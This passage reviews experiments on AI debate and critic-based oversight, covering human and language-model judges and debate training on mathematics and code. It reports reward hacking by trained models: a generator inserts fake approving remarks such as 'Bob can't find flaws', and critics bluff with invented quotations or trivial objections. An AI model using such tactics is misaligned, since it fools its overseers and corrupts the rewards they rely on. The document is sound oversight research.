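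For comparison, the researchers ran consultancies, in which the judge talks to a single expert who has a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. With GPT-4 in place of the human experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 2023, GPT-4 was poor at defending wrong answers, so a lone consultant was less likely to mislead the judge.

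Judges stated a probability for each answer instead of giving a bare verdict. Their score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability they finally gave the right answer and t is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who gives the right answer 80% after continuing twice scores −0.32 − 0.10 = −0.42. A judge who gives it only 1% scores −6.64 before any penalty for length. This is a proper scoring rule, like the one the OpenAI project proposed for debaters, but here it applies to the judge.

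The judges' scores were less impressive than their accuracy. A judge who immediately stated 50% and stopped would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so those in consultancies would have scored better on average by doing that. Confident mistakes account for much of the loss. In debates, judges were fairly well calibrated up to about 90% confidence, but when they were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time. If a developer trusted only these confident verdicts, about one in eight would still be wrong.

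Michael and colleagues also dropped the rule that a proven lie loses the debate. Their honest debaters sometimes misread the story, and at least one lied on purpose, believing it would help. It was also sometimes hard to tell whether a debater had lied. The judges only had to say which answer was probably right, but they usually ruled against an obvious liar anyway, which suggests that people adopt something like the rule without instruction. In 8% of the wrong verdicts in debates, or about two cases, the opponent had exposed a false statement by the honest debater. The number is small, but it is direct evidence that one error can make the right answer lose when debaters are good but imperfect.

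More often, the honest debater missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which happened in 46% of the wrong verdicts. In a quarter of them, the judge stopped after one round, before anyone could reply to the opening statements. The researchers didn't find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem, although questions about a short story give debaters fewer chances to obfuscate than physics questions do.

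Each question had one answer marked as correct, and after each debate the debaters rated whether it really was. They called it arguable 10% of the time and leaned towards incorrect another 3%. The researchers gave arguable answers a 50% chance of being right and estimated that even a perfect judge would reach only about 92.5% accuracy.

When more than one answer was arguable, the judges predicted which one the question writer had marked as correct. The researchers acknowledge that this is a judgement about how the data were produced. It gives every debate a definite result, but it depends on having a question writer. When a user asks an AI system an ambiguous question, there is no marked answer to predict, and the right reading depends on why the user wants to know. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters may then have to question the judge before committing to an answer. A debater could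 misuse this to talk the judge into a convenient reading of the question.

### Claims about COVID-19

People are more likely to have strong opinions about vaccines and masks than about the plot of an obscure science fiction story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks don't work. These participants judged 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. Each session had three rounds, and the judges gave a verdict and their confidence in it before and after.

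| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, all judges | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy, all judges | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Debate, mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Consultancy, mainstream judges | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Debate, sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Consultancy, sceptical judges | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate protected mainstream judges' correct beliefs better than consultancy did. A right verdict became wrong in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. When a lone consultant argued for a falsehood to a judge who had started out right, the judge gave in about half the time. Among sceptics, the final difference between debate and consultancy was small enough to be due to chance.

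Judges' stated confidence improved less than one might expect from their accuracy. The Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. A judge who always stated 50% would score 0.25.

Some of the ten-point difference between debate and consultancy could come from how the judges were selected. All 68 people judged consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and more careful. They were only slightly more accurate before the session, so they didn't know much more about the claims, but careful readers may gain more from any argument.

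The study treats every claim as either true or false, and the researchers removed claims that were too vague or depended on the date. Some of the remaining claims still involve matters of degree. One is that men "often" have higher levels of antibodies than women after exposure, and another is that silent transmission plays "only a minor role" in the spread of the disease. A debater could give an accurate percentage for either and leave the judge to decide whether it counts as "often" or "minor", though the correct answer has already been fixed by the label. When a judge gets such a claim wrong, the results don't show whether they misunderstood the evidence or used a different threshold.

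### Beliefs that change in both directions

Carro, Mester and colleagues (October 2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people as judges and gave each only one session, so that practice couldn't carry over. They chose ten unfamiliar topics, such as quantum computers and 3D-printed organs, and wrote ten pairs of one true and one false statement for each. About half the judges began with the right general belief about their topic, so the researchers could count changes both towards the truth and away from it. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, with three turns of up to 100 words each.

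Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, and debate changed many more judgements from wrong to right than from right to wrong. In consultancies, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. The gain from debate is large, but accuracy started below the 50% expected from guessing and ended not far above it.

When groups of judges voted after the debate, with each vote weighted by the judge's stated confidence, the accuracy of the group's decision rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate brought no further improvement. After debates, judges were right 61.3% of the time overall and 75.0% of the time when their stated confidence was at least 85 out of 100, though only 27.6% of verdicts were that confident. A developer could use stated confidence to discard doubtful verdicts without scoring any answer.

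AI judges gained much less. When the judges were given no beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, the only significant improvement, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a general belief about the topic, debate tended to strengthen it. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a correct belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one. The researchers also told the model to change its mind if the debate gave it strong reasons, which may have conflicted with the instruction to hold the belief.

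Each pair is meant to contain one true statement and one false one, but the researchers wrote the statements themselves and no experts in the subjects checked them. In one pair, the "true" statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained the existing market. The ban covered only flights over land, and Concorde still flew to New York and Washington. The "false" statement is that the United States put public money into research on supersonic passenger flight but changed its priorities after concluding that it wasn't viable. The government did fund such an aircraft, and Congress cancelled it in 1971. Both statements are partly correct, so a judge who knew the history well might have trouble choosing.

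Carro and colleagues worried that two models trained to be truthful would end up arguing the same position in different words, so they required each debater to keep to an assigned general view. In the debate about supersonic aircraft, one side had to maintain that such aircraft exist and the other that nobody has built a reliable one. The rule keeps the debaters' positions distinct and makes the verdict easy to mark. It also stops an honest debater from conceding the true part of the other side's statement, or from offering a third answer that is more accurate than either.

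## Tests of language-model judges without training

Debates between people are slow and expensive, so many researchers use AI models in every role. In the standard design, a stronger model plays the debaters, a weaker one judges, and each question has a known right answer. The difference in ability between the two models represents the difference between a future AI system and the people overseeing it. The researchers give the models instructions but don't train them to debate, then count how often the judge's verdict matches the known answer.

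### Two options, one of them right

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used this design for two-option questions about reading, mathematics, coding, logic and images. They compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears only one model. Judges did better with debate, but the gains were smaller than in earlier experiments where the judge couldn't see the story behind the questions. There was also some evidence that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more capable.

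In the two-option format, the judge, unlike a real overseer, knows that exactly one option is right, so an error in one proves the other correct. Suppose the options were the two medicine answers, A with its fatal dose and B with its four slips. The experimenters would have to mark one as correct, although neither is. A judge who learned that A's dose is fatal would pick B, but this wouldn't show whether the judge would accept B on its own or prefer an answer with one slip to an answer with four.

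### When both answers can be right or wrong

In *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight* (Elasky and Nakasako, 2026), two debaters each wrote their own solution to a problem and gave two rounds of speeches. The judge could rule that both solutions were right or that both were wrong. The problems came from BigCodeBench+, a set of programming tasks with automatic tests, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. GPT-5-nano judged GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3-8B.

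GPT-5-mini's two solutions were both correct in 82% of the programming rounds and 44% of the puzzle rounds. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 67% and 6%. Forcing the judge to name one winner would have made a correct solution lose in all these rounds. If the judge chose at random, the rewards would cancel out over time and the debaters would learn nothing from them. Training would instead encourage longer programs or more confident speeches if the judge preferred those. A forced choice would also make the judge look more accurate than it is, since a coin toss would pick a correct solution in at least 82% of GPT-5-mini's programming rounds.

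*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* recommends letting both debaters propose the same answer, as the original rules of debate do. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, dropped the two-solution format because debaters have no incentive to engage with each other if the judge marks each answer separately on its quality. Making the judge choose between the debaters gives them that incentive, but the verdict is meaningless when both are right.

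In the first study, Elasky and Nakasako compared debate with consultancies in which the models defended their own solutions without replying to each other. Debate did worse in 11 of 16 comparisons, tied in four and did better in one. When the judge saw only the solutions and none of the speeches, accuracy stayed the same or improved in nearly every case.

Debate did the most harm when both solutions were wrong. In GPT-5-mini's programming rounds, the judge accepted 30% of incorrect solutions when it saw no speeches, 39% after two consultancies and 90% after a debate. When both solutions failed the tests, its verdicts were right 11% of the time after debates and 62% after consultancies. The rules didn't guarantee that either solution was correct, but Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them must be right.

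The same researchers later gave a different explanation, that many of the tests were faulty. The instructions for one task in the original benchmark ask for a program that produces a series for a range of dates, including the first and last. The range from 1 to 10 January should therefore give ten days, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that produced ten, the judge accepted them, and the test marked all three wrong. Elasky and Nakasako had already repaired some tasks before the February experiments, after finding 171 with broken tests and 208 with ambiguous instructions. A later review flagged 646 of the original 1,140 tasks, so many faults had probably survived the first repair.

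The puzzles have exact solutions, so faulty tests can't account for the results on them. In the version where GPT-5-mini wrote one solution and a second copy criticised it, the judge was right 72.6% of the time after debates and 78.0% after consultancies. Debate did better only when each debater drafted four speeches and delivered the highest-scoring one, with 80.1% against 75.0% for consultancy.

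### One answer and one critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, keeps the single solution and uses stronger models. The experiment has four steps:

1. A proposer writes a solution.
2. A critic, which is another copy of the same model, says whether it agrees and why.
3. The two exchange further speeches.
4. The judge rules the solution correct or incorrect.

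The critic may agree with the proposer, so the debaters can be both right or both wrong. In the consultancy used for comparison, the proposer defends the solution without a critic.

The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the earlier puzzle set. In June 2026, the researchers added olympiad mathematics. They mainly report macro-F1, the average of the judge's scores for identifying correct solutions and for identifying incorrect ones. This measure penalises a judge that always gives the same verdict. If 60.8% of solutions are correct and the judge accepts them all, its accuracy is 60.8% but its macro-F1 is only 0.378.

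| Task | Debater and judge | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.766 | 0.906 | +10.8 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.615 | 0.773 | +10.9 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.692 | 0.833 | +7.6 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.777 | 0.791 | +1.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.741 | 0.739 | +0.6 |
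| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.535 | 0.690 | +2.5 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.682 | 0.746 | +5.0 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.541 | 0.575 | +1.5 |

Debate helped in five of the eight cases. The accuracy changes in the other three (gpt-oss on code, and the smaller Qwen pair on code and mathematics) could easily be due to chance. On code and puzzles, most of the benefit came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three pairings that improved, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before.

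A reader of *When does debate help a weak judge?* objected that macro-F1 could favour debate just because consultancy makes judges agree too often. Elasky and colleagues then published the accuracy figures in the last column. The gains remain, but some are much smaller. For the larger Qwen pair on mathematics, the gain was 15.5 points in macro-F1 but only 2.5 points in accuracy. The same reader thought the method sounded more like "a scaffolded grader" than adversarial debate, because no one has to oppose anyone else. Elasky and colleagues agreed that it isn't adversarial. The results are therefore better evidence about the value of criticism than about whether competition makes debaters honest.

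The further speeches made no measurable difference. In the pairings that improved on code and puzzles, the judge gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases whether or not it saw those speeches. The theory of debate relies on several turns to narrow a large disagreement to a small one, but here the critic could usually state a small, checkable objection at once. These debaters also wrote free-form speeches, without the recursive rules of Barnes and colleagues. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines that format.

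In all of these tasks, a single error makes a solution incorrect, whether it is one failed hidden test for a program or one wrong square in a puzzle grid. Many of the incorrect solutions were presumably partly correct, but a critic who finds one counterexample still gives the judge sufficient reason to reject the solution. The experiments therefore test debate where its one-flaw rule fits best, and they don't show how a judge would treat an answer with only minor errors.

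### When a critic's objection helps

In every pairing on code and puzzles, the debater model was better at checking solutions than at writing them. Models that solved 60–74% of the problems were right 76–91% of the time when checking solutions. This advantage wasn't enough for debate to help. According to Elasky and colleagues, the critic also has to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge has to check the critic's objection instead of just summarising it.

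Both conditions held in the three pairings that improved and failed in the other two. The smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better than its judge, and the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge. In the samples of correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge had done its own checking in 67–82% of cases without a critic but only 16–31% with one. In the pairings that improved, judges checked in at least 78% of cases. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and because the two conditions always occurred together, the study can't show which matters more.

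An earlier version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes a case where checking worked. A program had to build a tree with n points so that certain sizes added up to a given total s. The program rejected totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the supplied examples and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge could see the error by following a single case, n = 3 and s = 3, which the program did not reject even though the minimum is 5.

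In another case, a gpt-oss critic correctly said that a program would fail for n = 0. The judge's table of checks included a special rule for n = 0 that the program did not contain, and the judge rejected the objection with high confidence. Under the theory, the critic should have won, because its objection was correct and easy to check.

Even the better judges may defer to the critic more than they check it. In the pairings that improved, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the critic's. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of relevant cases it identified) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of this drop is probably because the critic fails on harder cases, but Elasky and colleagues also suspect that the judge is mostly "rubber stamping". A rubber-stamping judge works well with a capable and honest critic, but it gives the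 critic no incentive to be honest. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) suggests that human participants in an earlier oversight experiment did well partly by deferring to the model whenever they didn't know the answer.

The benefit of debate also shrinks as the judge improves. When Qwen3.5-122B replaced the 35B model as the judge of its own code debates, the advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points of macro-F1, because the larger judge did much better in consultancies and about as well in debates. Giving the smaller judge simpler instructions cut the advantage to 7.3 points, so about half of the original advantage came from instructions that had made that judge worse at consultancy.

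These findings help explain the February result, since Qwen3-4B was a judge in both studies and didn't benefit in either. They don't fully explain it, because the later study also changed the programming tasks, debaters and format.

### Naming the error

When a single claim decides a debate, the critic must be able to find the false one. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could identify errors in long solutions that experts had checked. The models worked alone, without a debate. They labeled each solution correct or flawed, then described any error they had found. A Claude model compared their descriptions with the experts'.

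The researchers tested eight models from 2024 and 2025, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. The table gives the best result of any model on each set. The first score is F1 for identifying correct solutions or sentences. The second is the share of flawed items where the model found the same error as the expert.

| Material | Correct or flawed (F1) | Error named |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.937 | 80% |
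| Graduate-level science | 0.799 | 69% |
| Mathematics | 0.872 | 87% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 0.970 | 77% |
| Arguments with the right conclusion but wrong reasons | – | 40% |
| Surgery, sentence by sentence | 0.936 | 82% |

On the science questions, the best model failed to identify the first error that experts had found in 31% of flawed solutions. Some of these misses would not matter in a debate, because the model may have found a later error that would also convince a judge. GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at judging whether a science solution was flawed, but worse at identifying the error. An ordinary accuracy test doesn't measure this difference, because it gives full credit to a judge that rejects a flawed solution for the wrong reason.

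The models did worst on arguments with the right conclusion about whether a program works but the wrong reasons for it. Human experts did even worse, at 26%, and Recchia and colleagues suspect that some of the errors are ambiguous. Errors seem easier to find when they lead to a visibly wrong conclusion, so critics may miss many of the flaws that count against a correct answer under debate's strict rule.

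The same problem arose in the mathematics debates. Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the right number through steps that made no sense, even on recent olympiad problems they were unlikely to have seen in training. In one debate, the critic accepted the key claim of a proof without checking it, and the final answer happened to be correct. Because the label covers only the final answer, the critic's approval counts as a success.

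Their proposed next step is mathematics graded by a rubric, a list of separate requirements for a good solution. Each requirement is a small claim that a critic can dispute and a judge can settle with a verdict. Adding up the verdicts would still produce a graded accuracy score, and someone would have to decide how much each requirement counts.

### How much more the truth earns

A protocol can produce accurate judgments without providing any oversight. If a model chooses which answer to defend and the judge believes whatever it says, the judge is usually right, because current models usually choose the right answer. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) therefore measures how much a model gains by defending the truth.

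They run the protocol twice on each question. The model argues for the true answer in one run and for the false answer in the other. The agent score difference is

ASD = log p⊤ − log p⊥,

where p⊤ is the probability the judge gives the true answer after the model has argued for it, and p⊥ is the probability the judge gives the false answer after the model has argued for that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. They needn't add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. A protocol where the judge believes everything scores zero, since a lie earns as much as the truth.

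The experiment used a version of the measure based on the Brier score, which simplifies to 2(p⊤ − p⊥) and ranges from −2 to 2. GPT-4o mini judged 100 school mathematics problems. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the number and order of turns. The judge scored 1.24 alone and 1.23 after hearing one side's argument. Consultancies, where the judge could also ask questions, scored only 0.28 to 0.37. The judge gave the true answer about 0.71 more probability than the false one in the best form of debate, and 0.62 more without debate. This is a modest gain on a small set of easy problems with one judge. The measure also relies on models to imitate honest and dishonest debaters convincingly when instructed.

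Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues say that quality ratings could replace the labels "true" and "false". One could then measure whether better answers score higher, but the result would depend on the ratings. Suppose a protocol accepts answer A to a medical question 20% of the time and answer B 70% of the time. If the rating is the share of true claims, A is better, so the score difference (better minus worse) is −0.5 and the protocol appears to favor the worse answer. If the rating reflects what happens to the patient, B is better and the difference is +0.5.

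Comparing answers that differ in only one claim avoids most of this difficulty. Correcting the year of approval in B makes B more accurate under any set of positive weights, and correcting the dose in A does the same for A. An experimenter could run the protocol on each answer before and after the correction and compare the rewards. A protocol that handles mixed answers well should raise the reward slightly for correcting the year and substantially for correcting the dose. Someone still has to judge that the dose matters more, but doesn't have to weight all ten claims.

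An average score difference could also hide rare failures. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst score differences too, which would matter for a protocol that usually rewards the truth but sometimes fails to catch a fatal dose in an answer.

### An experiment with mixed answers

Tests without training can show whether a critic gives a judge useful information and whether the judge uses it, but not what debaters would learn if their rewards depended on this judge. A judge that accepts critiques without checking them may do well with critics that have never been rewarded for deceiving it, and badly once training rewards them for exploiting its habits. The tests described here also label each solution as correct or incorrect, so they can't show whether a judge distinguishes slips from material flaws.

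Some of the material for a direct test already exists. Recchia and colleagues published 212 solutions to surgery questions, with about 11 sentences each, and experts judged every sentence separately. An experiment could use them as follows:

1. Experts state what each answer is for, such as helping a surgeon choose a procedure, and correct every error to produce a sound version.
2. They write three more versions, one with a single slip, one with four slips and one with a single material flaw.
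3. A weak judge sees each version with a critic's objection and the proposer's reply, and accepts or rejects it.
4. The same judge also grades each version from 0 to 1 without a critic, and separately chooses between pairs of versions after a debate.
5. The judge names the sentence that decided each verdict, and the researchers compare it with the experts' labels.

With ten claims in each answer, the possible grading rules make different predictions:

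| Version | Share of true claims | Any flaw is enough to reject | Only a material flaw is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1.0 | Accept | Accept |
| One slip | 0.9 | Reject | Accept |
| Four slips | 0.6 | Reject | Accept |
| One material flaw | 0.9 | Reject | Reject |

The most informative comparison is between versions with one slip and versions with one material flaw, because averaging gives both the same score. If the true acceptance rates were 75% and 60%, the experiment would need about 150 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The surgery set is large enough.

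Some of the critic's objections should be false, which would show whether the judge checks them. Others should attack a minor slip in an answer that also contains a material flaw, which would show whether the judge accepts the answer when the critic misses that flaw. The judge should also see some objections without the proposer's reply, to test whether an argument about materiality improves the verdict or just helps the proposer excuse a serious error.

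A further version could contain only true sentences, arranged to suggest something false. A critic could object to the false impression, and the experiment would measure how often the judge understood the objection.

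## Training experiments with verdicts and averaged scores

Training improves a model by rewarding some of its attempts more than others. If all the attempts earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. Training may therefore need graded scores even where optimal play doesn't require them.

### When ten claims must all be true

Suppose each of a model's answers makes ten claims, and each claim is true with probability p, independently of the others. A reward equal to the share of true claims averages p. A reward of 1 if all ten claims are true and 0 otherwise averages p¹⁰, which is 0.35 for p = 0.9 and about 0.001 for p = 0.5.

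How much this matters depends on the training algorithm. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common choice for language models, has the model answer the same question several times and compares each reward r with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer in the group earns 0, the model learns nothing from that question, because no answer scored better than another. The last column below gives the chance that eight attempts include at least one flawless answer and one flawed one.

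| p | Average share of true claims | Chance that one answer is flawless | Chance that eight attempts differ under the all-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.03 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 97% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 55% |

At p = 0.5, only about one question in 128 gives the model anything to learn from. The all-or-nothing reward also hardly distinguishes a weak model from a slightly better one. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.1 to the share of true claims but only 0.005 to the chance of a flawless answer. For a good model, raising p from 0.9 to 0.95 adds only 0.05 to the share but 0.25 to the chance of a flawless answer. The two rewards are equally sensitive to changes in p at p ≈ 0.77.

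A model can also earn the all-or-nothing reward more often without knowing more, by leaving out claims it is unsure of. Suppose five of its ten claims are each 99% likely to be true and the other five are each 50% likely. The full answer is entirely true 3% of the time, but an answer with only the five safe claims is entirely true 95% of the time. Leaving out the doubtful claims also raises the average share of claims that are true, though only from 0.745 to 0.99.

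### Debate training on mathematics problems

Early experiments trained models to argue for a side. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the first gain in judge accuracy from such training. Each debater defended an assigned answer to a two-option reading question, and that answer was wrong half the time. This training may help a judge decide more accurately, but it doesn't teach a model which answer to give.

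In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which Google DeepMind published in August 2026, the model chooses its own answer. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where an AI judge supplies the reward. Each debate has four steps:

1. Alice, the generator, writes a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem.
2. Bob, the critic, reads it and writes a critique. The word limit was 50, 100 or 150, depending on the training run.
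3. A weaker model reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. The judge does this eight times. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest.

One model, about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both parts and learns from both. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, is not trained. On its own, the judge solves about 67% of the held-out problems. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

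The team knew the right answers but used them in debate training only to measure progress. For comparison, it ran the same training without Bob, so the judge read only Alice's solution. To estimate the best result a judge could match, it also trained a model by checking each final answer against the known one.

If six of the eight votes favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. These scores reflect how much the judge's verdict varies, not how much of each answer is correct. A right answer with a confusing explanation might earn 0.75, while a solution with nine sound steps and one fatal error earns 0 if the judge rejects it every time. The judge's verdict may well vary more on a nearly correct solution than on a hopeless one, but the rules don't ensure this.

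The eight votes are meant to reduce noise. If the judge favours Alice with probability 0.75, a single vote gives her a reward of either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.43. The average of eight independent votes has the same expected value, 0.75, but a standard deviation of 0.15.

### A small gain in accuracy and a steadier judge

Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The comparison uses four training runs with a critic, three without and one with known answers. The team estimates a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

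The more important difference came after accuracy peaked. With Bob, Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, but without him it fell while her reward kept rising. She was reward hacking, raising her reward by exploiting the judge's errors. This matters because on a task without known answers, a developer couldn't see when accuracy had peaked and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

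The team tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the verdicts always match the known answers and about 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to them. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 5 of the 25 wrong ones. The coefficient is then 0.73. If Alice becomes so persuasive that the judge accepts 74 of the correct solutions and 20 of the wrong ones, it drops to 0.34, although 79% of the verdicts are still right. In the experiment, the coefficient fell steadily without Bob and stayed high for much longer with him.

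Without Bob, Alice learned to insert comments that imitated an approving judge or critic. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one example problem, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a secretary's pile in that order during the day, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. At lunch, a colleague learns only that the secretary has already typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. Alice answered 128, one for each set of letters from 1 to 7 that could still be on the pile. She assumed that letter 9 arrives after lunch and that the secretary types it first. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 in the morning, or may receive it after typing some of the others, so the right answer is 704. The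 judge accepted Alice's solution, which included the remark "Bob can't find flaws" although no critic took part.

In a debate from a later stage of training, Bob defeated a wrong answer with one short objection. The problem asked for the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers. Alice's answer required a certain sum to be about 3.6, and her method represented the numbers as the three roots of a cubic equation. Bob pointed out that at this value the equation has only one real root, so no such numbers exist. The judge could therefore reject Alice's answer without knowing the right one. This is close to what the theory of debate describes, where one contested claim decides the verdict.

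### Instructions to raise only material flaws

In most runs, the team told Bob to be an "Honest Broker". If Alice was wrong, he was to explain the single error that changed her final answer and leave out minor issues. If she was right, he was to confirm that he had found no material flaws. Bob often conceded early in training, but by the end he rarely did, and he had learned to complain about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether the numbers were real or complex.

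His reward explains why. Suppose Alice is right and the judge would accept her answer in all eight votes. Bob gets 0 for agreeing. If he complains about an ambiguity and one vote changes, he gets 0.125. In the experiment, such complaints sometimes won Bob some votes but rarely a majority. A rule that gave the whole reward to whoever won the majority would usually have given him nothing for them, but then neither debater would have known how close the vote was.

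When different instructions told Bob only to present the strongest evidence against Alice's solution, he ended up behaving the same way. In another test, the instructions told Alice to hide an error and defend a wrong final answer. She did this at first but later ignored the instruction, and her accuracy peaked at about the same level as usual. Solving the problem was presumably an easier way to win than defending a mistake. Models are therefore unlikely to keep following instructions to raise only material flaws if training also rewards them for raising trivial ones.

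Trivial objections did limited damage here because the judge ruled only on the final answer. If the answer was right, the judge had no grounds to reject a solution for a skipped step or a clumsy definition, although the instructions made an exception for solutions that relied on an advanced theorem without proving it. Medical advice has no single final answer, so a judge can't use one to decide which flaws matter.

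Under the one-flaw rule, a proven error would be enough to reject a solution. In the DeepMind experiment, a judge who finds an error must still work out whether the final answer is right, and may have to solve the problem alone because Alice's reasoning is no longer reliable. The team notes that this loses some of debate's theoretical advantage.

Bob seems to have more trouble persuading the judge than telling whether a solution is right. He learned reasonably well when the team used the known answers to train him only to say whether a solution was right, but he improved only slowly when it rewarded him for leading the frozen judge to the right verdict. The team suspects that the judge's verdicts were too erratic or too hard to change for him to learn from.

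### Word limits and false objections

In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer, and he soon won almost every debate because the judge favoured long critiques. Alice's accuracy then collapsed, according to the team's summary of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The team thinks debate training teaches debaters to hack the judge by default unless the rules restrain them.

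Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented the collapse and led to similar peak accuracy. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive, used bold type and sometimes dominated the game, though Alice's accuracy held steady. However, a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. For a long factual answer, a tight limit would push Bob towards a single objection, which suits the one-flaw rule, but it wouldn't make him choose the most important flaw.

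False objections were more of a problem with a weaker judge. The team weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words. Bob then relied on bluffs, such as inventing quotations from Alice's solution or claiming that she had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable and brought her accuracy almost up to the level reached with the normal judge, although she too wrote in capitals and made accusations against Bob. With the normal judge, a reply made no difference.

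The team accepts that Bob may lie and compares him to a defence lawyer, who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. The developer keeps only Alice's first answer after training, so a false objection does harm only if it distorts the reward she learns from.

Wells and colleagues (2026) found that the generator's accuracy rose under this reward even though the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a version with more turns, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the last turn, when the generator could no longer answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes their work as concurrent and similar in design, but with easier problems that the model could mostly solve before training.

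Accuracy can rise even when the judge makes many mistakes, because training compares attempts with one another. If the judge accepts 30% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones, a right solution still gets a higher reward on average. But if the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected everything, all the rewards would be equal and the generator would stop learning, as it does when none of its answers is flawless.

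The DeepMind team also tried a reward based on comparison, in which the judge saw two solutions to the same problem, without a critic, and chose the better one. Comparing answers has advantages in theory when every answer is flawed, but this reward led to faster hacking than the plain verdict did, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. The experiment shows that comparison alone doesn't prevent hacking. But it was preliminary and used problems with definite answers, so it doesn't rule out comparisons for partly correct answers, especially with critics to point out the worst flaws. Preliminary debates that allowed draws, or that used a critic that didn't learn, did no better than training without a critic.

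More elaborate payoffs may not be safer. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models in a prover–estimator game and reported misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

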